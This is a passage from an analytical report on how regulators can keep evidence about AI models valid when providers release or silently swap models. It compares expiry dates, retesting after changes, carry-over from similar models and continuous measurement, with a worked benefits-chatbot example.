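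The findings most likely to last are often too general to settle a decision. A regulator may be fairly confident that a chatbot persuades people by giving them a lot of information quickly. But to judge whether limiting political chatbots is worthwhile, the regulator also needs to know how many votes current models could change, and that number may be different for the next models released.

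## Rules for keeping evidence valid across model releases

Nobody can repeat every study each time a developer releases a model, so regulators need a rule for how long a result stays valid. The rule can set an expiry date, require a new test when the model changes, let evidence about one model cover a similar one, or call for continuous measurement.

### A fixed expiry date

Under New York City's law on hiring tools, Local Law 144, an employer may not use a tool more than a year after its last bias audit (NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*). The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and tell candidates about the tool, and the city can fine the employer for each day it fails to comply (National Law Review, 2026).

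An inspector can easily check a date without knowing how the tool works. Even so, New York State's Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law was "ineffective", partly because of inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A rule that depended on inspectors noticing changes in a model would probably be even harder to enforce.

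Annual audits are also not timed to model changes. If a vendor replaces the model once, at a random point in the year, the audit will describe the current model for only six months of that year on average. Quarterly audits would cut the average gap between a replacement and the next audit from six months to about six weeks, but they would cost four times as much, and three of the four would check a model that hadn't changed since the last audit. Even a new audit can be out of date, because the city's rule allows auditors to use historical data, which may come from an earlier version of the tool.

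### How much notice providers give

An employer could arrange a new audit in time if it knew that its model was going to be replaced. Facchini read the public documents of the companies that supplied the models in the founder audit and compared the notice they promise for established models with the notice they actually gave.

| Company | Notice promised | Notice given |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | 3 months for GPT-4.1 |
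| Mistral | 6 months | 3 months for Mistral Large 2411 |
| Anthropic | 60 days | No retirement to compare |
| Together AI, which hosted DeepSeek's model | 2 to 3 weeks | Only a removal date for DeepSeek-V3.1 |
| Google | None | 3.5 months for Gemini 2.0 Flash |

In the two cases where Facchini could compare promised notice with actual notice, the company gave half of what it had promised. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but OpenAI didn't say whether either applied. Two cases are too few to show that companies usually break these promises. But even a company that keeps its promise gives at most six months' notice, so an employer can't assume that the model it audits today will still be available when the audit expires.

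The promises are also weak. None of the contracts Facchini read guarantees a stable model or advance notice of changes. Companies put their notice periods, which cover retirements but not smaller changes, in online documentation that they can edit at any time. OpenAI acknowledges that it adjusts its infrastructure several times a year and that the same model may then answer differently, but it gives no dates. In Facchini's reading, the EU's AI Act doesn't require notice of changes to a model that another company has built into a high-risk system.

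### Retesting when the model changes

The second kind of rule requires a new test when the model changes. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) set out such a rule in the safety chapter of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The European Commission says the chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. It covers severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks, so it wouldn't normally apply to a biased hiring tool. A regulator could still use the same method for such tools.

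Before releasing a model, the developer writes a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" this explanation. Examples include:

- further training, new tools or more computing power for each answer
- a material change in how people use the model
- a serious incident or near miss involving this model or a similar one
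- new evidence that the original tests don't reflect real use.

A developer that deliberately changes a model must repeat the full risk assessment and finish the new report before releasing the change. In other cases it has "a reasonable amount of time". Either way, it must give the EU's AI Office access to the updated report within five business days of confirming it.

To cover changes that nobody has noticed, the developer must also update the report at least every six months if the model is among the developer's most capable on the market. The developer can skip this update if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than another one for every risk the developer has identified. The exception for an upcoming release is awkward for customers who stay with the older model, because the report on that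 model can then become more than six months old.

Retesting after each change avoids paying to test the same model twice, but someone has to know about the change and judge whether it matters. Under the code, the developer makes that judgement, and it has an interest in calling a change minor. An agency that rents the model may not know it has changed.

The agency also needs enough time to run the test. Under the code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations of severe risks. A test that long would fit within Anthropic's 60 days but not within Together AI's two to three weeks.

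In December 2022, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the power to approve some changes to medical software in advance. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan describing the changes, how it will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan. For example, a plan might let a company retrain its tumour-detection software, provided the new version still detects at least 92% of the tumours in a fixed set of test scans.

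These plans reduce arguments about which changes matter, because the manufacturer and the regulator settle most of those questions in advance. They work best when the manufacturer controls the changes. A company that builds its product on another firm's chatbot can promise to test each new version before switching to it, but it can't keep that promise if the other firm redirects its requests to a new version without warning.

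### Carrying evidence over to a similar model

The EU code also lets a developer rely partly on the evaluation of an earlier model, called a "safe reference model". The developer must know enough about how the reference model works and behaves, and must have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. The reference model must also have passed a full risk assessment that the developer reported to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025. A model that qualifies by its release date may never have gone through the code's own assessment.

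A new model counts as similarly safe or safer with regard to a particular risk if it meets three conditions:

1. The developer doesn't reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause that kind of harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error, on all the relevant quick benchmarks, which must be at least state of the art. The developer may disregard minor gains in capability that don't materially increase the risk.
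3. There are no known differences in design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to increase the risk materially, and no other reason to think it has increased.

The developer must leave a safety margin wide enough to cover errors in the tests and gaps in its knowledge. If the new model qualifies, the developer doesn't need independent evaluators to test it for that risk. Qualifying can also exempt the developer from publishing summaries of its safety reports, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. If the reference model later loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

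The benchmark condition excludes many new flagship models, because they usually score higher than their predecessors, so it is more useful for smaller, cheaper models. The condition makes sense for risks that grow with ability, such as help with weapons. It would be a poor rule for bias, because a less capable model can easily be more biased.

Equal scores are also weaker evidence of equal capability than they seem. Suppose the old and new models each answer 400 questions about dangerous biology and get 30% right. If their answers are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −6 to 6 percentage points, so the new model could be noticeably more capable. Narrowing the interval to 2 points either way would take about 4,000 questions per model, too many for a quick test.

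Small increases could also add up over several releases. If each new model scored one point higher than the last and the developer dismissed each increase as negligible, the fifth new model would score five points higher than the original. To catch this, the developer can compare every new model with the same fully assessed model.

### Running the same tests on every release

The fourth approach, which Parikh proposes, is to send the same fixed sets of questions to every new release, without waiting for a date or an announcement. A test in which a model only answers questions cost a median of three cents per model at September 2026 prices. A test of a coding assistant cost about two dollars for each combination of model and software. These figures exclude the researcher's time, such as time spent reading transcripts to decide what to count.

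Even an inexpensive test can mislead if it uses only one wording. Adding "right?" made newer models less likely to agree, but when Parikh replaced it with "maybe?", all 45 models agreed more often than with neutral wording, by 19.6 points on average. Someone who had tested only "right?" would have concluded that new models resist prompts to agree. Developers may also train new models on questions that have been public for a while, so Parikh recommends adding fresh ones.

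The software around a model may also affect its behaviour. In Parikh's coding test, Gemini 3.5 Flash silently went along with a user's false claim in three of six replies when it ran in Google's own software, and in all six when it ran in another program. If the software had no effect, a gap this large would still occur about 18% of the time, so six replies in each program are too few to tell whether it does.

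Frequent testing also produces false alarms. If a regulator tracks ten behaviours over twelve releases at the 5% significance level, it makes 120 comparisons and should expect six apparent changes even if nothing has changed. It can treat an apparent change as a reason to run a larger test rather than as a finding.

*Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes monitoring a model's real work. When a bank officer asks a model whether to approve a mortgage, for instance, a second model scores whether the recommendation follows the bank's policy and whether evidence supports the reasons given. The system also records whether the officer overrides the recommendation. The bank can then compare the scores for all its models or look at each one separately.

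This would cover situations that a fixed set of questions leaves out. But the judge is an AI model too, so it may share the faults of the models it scores. So far, Tempest-Walters has shown only that the judge gave the same scores in two runs on a small set of published conversations. It leaves whether low scores predict harm to later research.

### What a study should record

All four rules require an official to know which model a finding is about. Only 7 of the 40 studies that Iacono examined gave a dated version or an equally precise identifier. Iacono proposes several practices for researchers:

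- Record the exact identifier, the dates of the test, how the researchers reached the model, and its instructions, settings and tools. "ChatGPT" is not enough.
- Write dated sentences. "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%" remains true after a new release, while "Large language models achieve 68%" may not.
- When a journal accepts the paper, add a note listing the relevant releases since the test and the conclusions they might affect. This doesn't require any new testing.
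- If a claim is important and likely to change, repeat a small part of the test on a successor. The researchers should choose the questions beforehand, concentrating on difficult or safety-critical cases, and publish the result as an addition that leaves the original unchanged.
- Name a date or an event that will prompt the next review.

Most of these practices take almost no effort. The repeat test takes more, and it can't replace a full one. For example, if a successor answers 70% of the hardest questions correctly and the original answered 40%, its overall score may have risen by much less than 30 points. Iacono acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether these small repeats predict the results of full ones.

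Even an exact identifier doesn't always show which model answered. Iacono notes that Anthropic could pass requests for Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8 if they triggered a safeguard. Facchini therefore wants every reply to include the name of the model that produced it. This would expose some substitutions but not every change. The elite premium of Claude Fable 5.1, for example, rose within five weeks while the model name in its replies stayed the same.

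### Auditing a class of models

Facchini's more ambitious proposal is to audit a class of models, such as one provider's successive models, instead of a single model. If language models favour founders from elite universities because they were trained on similar data, evidence about the whole class should remain valid after a company retires one model, and a regulator wouldn't have to start again.

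Applying a finding about a class of models to each model in it works badly if the models differ. In Facchini's tests of six models on six pitches, the elite premium was statistically significant in 33 of the 36 combinations after correction. All three exceptions involved GPT-5.6 Sol, for which the premium was significant on only three of the six pitches.

The size of the premium varied even more. Across the 36 combinations, the average was d = 0.49 and the variance in true effects was 0.046. The 95% prediction interval for a new combination of model and pitch runs from about 0.06 to 0.92, from almost no premium to a large one. This interval is probably too narrow for a new model, because the data come from only six models.

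Auditing a class of models can give stronger grounds for suspecting an untested model than for clearing it. If six of six models passed a bias audit, the true pass rate in the class could still be as low as 54%, even if the six were a random sample. An employer that skipped its own audit because other models had passed would be taking a large risk with its applicants.

### A finding about a chatbot that has been replaced

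In an invented example, a benefits agency has a chatbot on its website. In October 2025, the agency tested it with 1,000 questions from people who were entitled to a benefit. The chatbot wrongly told 2% of them that they weren't, which was within the 4% limit the agency had set beforehand. Staff checked every answer at a cost of 20 each, or 20,000 in total.

In April 2026 the provider replaced the chatbot's model. The new model is wrong 5% of the time, but nobody knows this yet. The chatbot gets 10,000 such questions a month, so it now wrongly turns away 300 more people each month. The table shows what the agency would do under each rule.

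| Rule | What the agency does | Cost | Extra people turned away before it finds the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year expiry | Full test in October 2026 | 20,000 a year | 1,800 |
| Retest after a change | Full test in April 2026 | 20,000 per change | None with enough notice, or 300 if the test finishes a month late |
| Carry-over | 200 questions in April, then a full test if more than 4 answers are wrong | 4,000, or 24,000 with the full test | The same as for a retest if the short test catches the problem |
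| Continuous measurement | 100 new questions every month, with an alarm at 6 wrong answers | 24,000 a year | About 780 on average |

Even the full test would wrongly pass the new model about 8% of the time, because a model that is wrong 5% of the time will sometimes give 40 or fewer wrong answers in 1,000.

The short carry-over test would miss the problem about 3% of the time. But it would also fail a replacement exactly as good as the old model 37% of the time, and the agency would then have to pay for the full test. With 50 questions and a limit of one wrong answer, the test would miss the problem 28% of the time. These figures assume that the short test contains the right mix of questions. If the new model's mistakes mostly concern disability benefits and few of the test questions cover those benefits, the agency will probably keep relying on the old finding.

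If the model has changed, the monthly test has a 38% chance of detecting it each month, so detection takes about 2.6 months on average. The test has a 5% chance of still missing the change after six months. If the model hasn't changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 17%. But the monthly test is the only one of the four that doesn't depend on the provider's announcements and can still detect a change within a few months. Using an AI judge would make it much cheaper, but staff would need to check a sample of the judge's decisions.

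A class audit would help less. If other agencies' chatbots had error rates between 1% and 8%, the agency would know that its new model might exceed the 4% limit, but it would still have to test the model to find out whether it did.

If the agency discovers the replacement only in October 2026, the old result still accurately describes the old chatbot, but it is no longer a good reason to leave the new one unsupervised. The agency should run the full test, because some of the people the new chatbot wrongly turns away may never apply again. While it waits for the result, the agency can leave the chatbot running and have staff check the answers that tell people not to apply.

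After that, the agency would do best to retest before every announced replacement, stop relying on each result after a year, and keep asking the monthly questions to catch unannounced changes. If the chatbot only gave out office opening hours, the short carry-over test would be enough.
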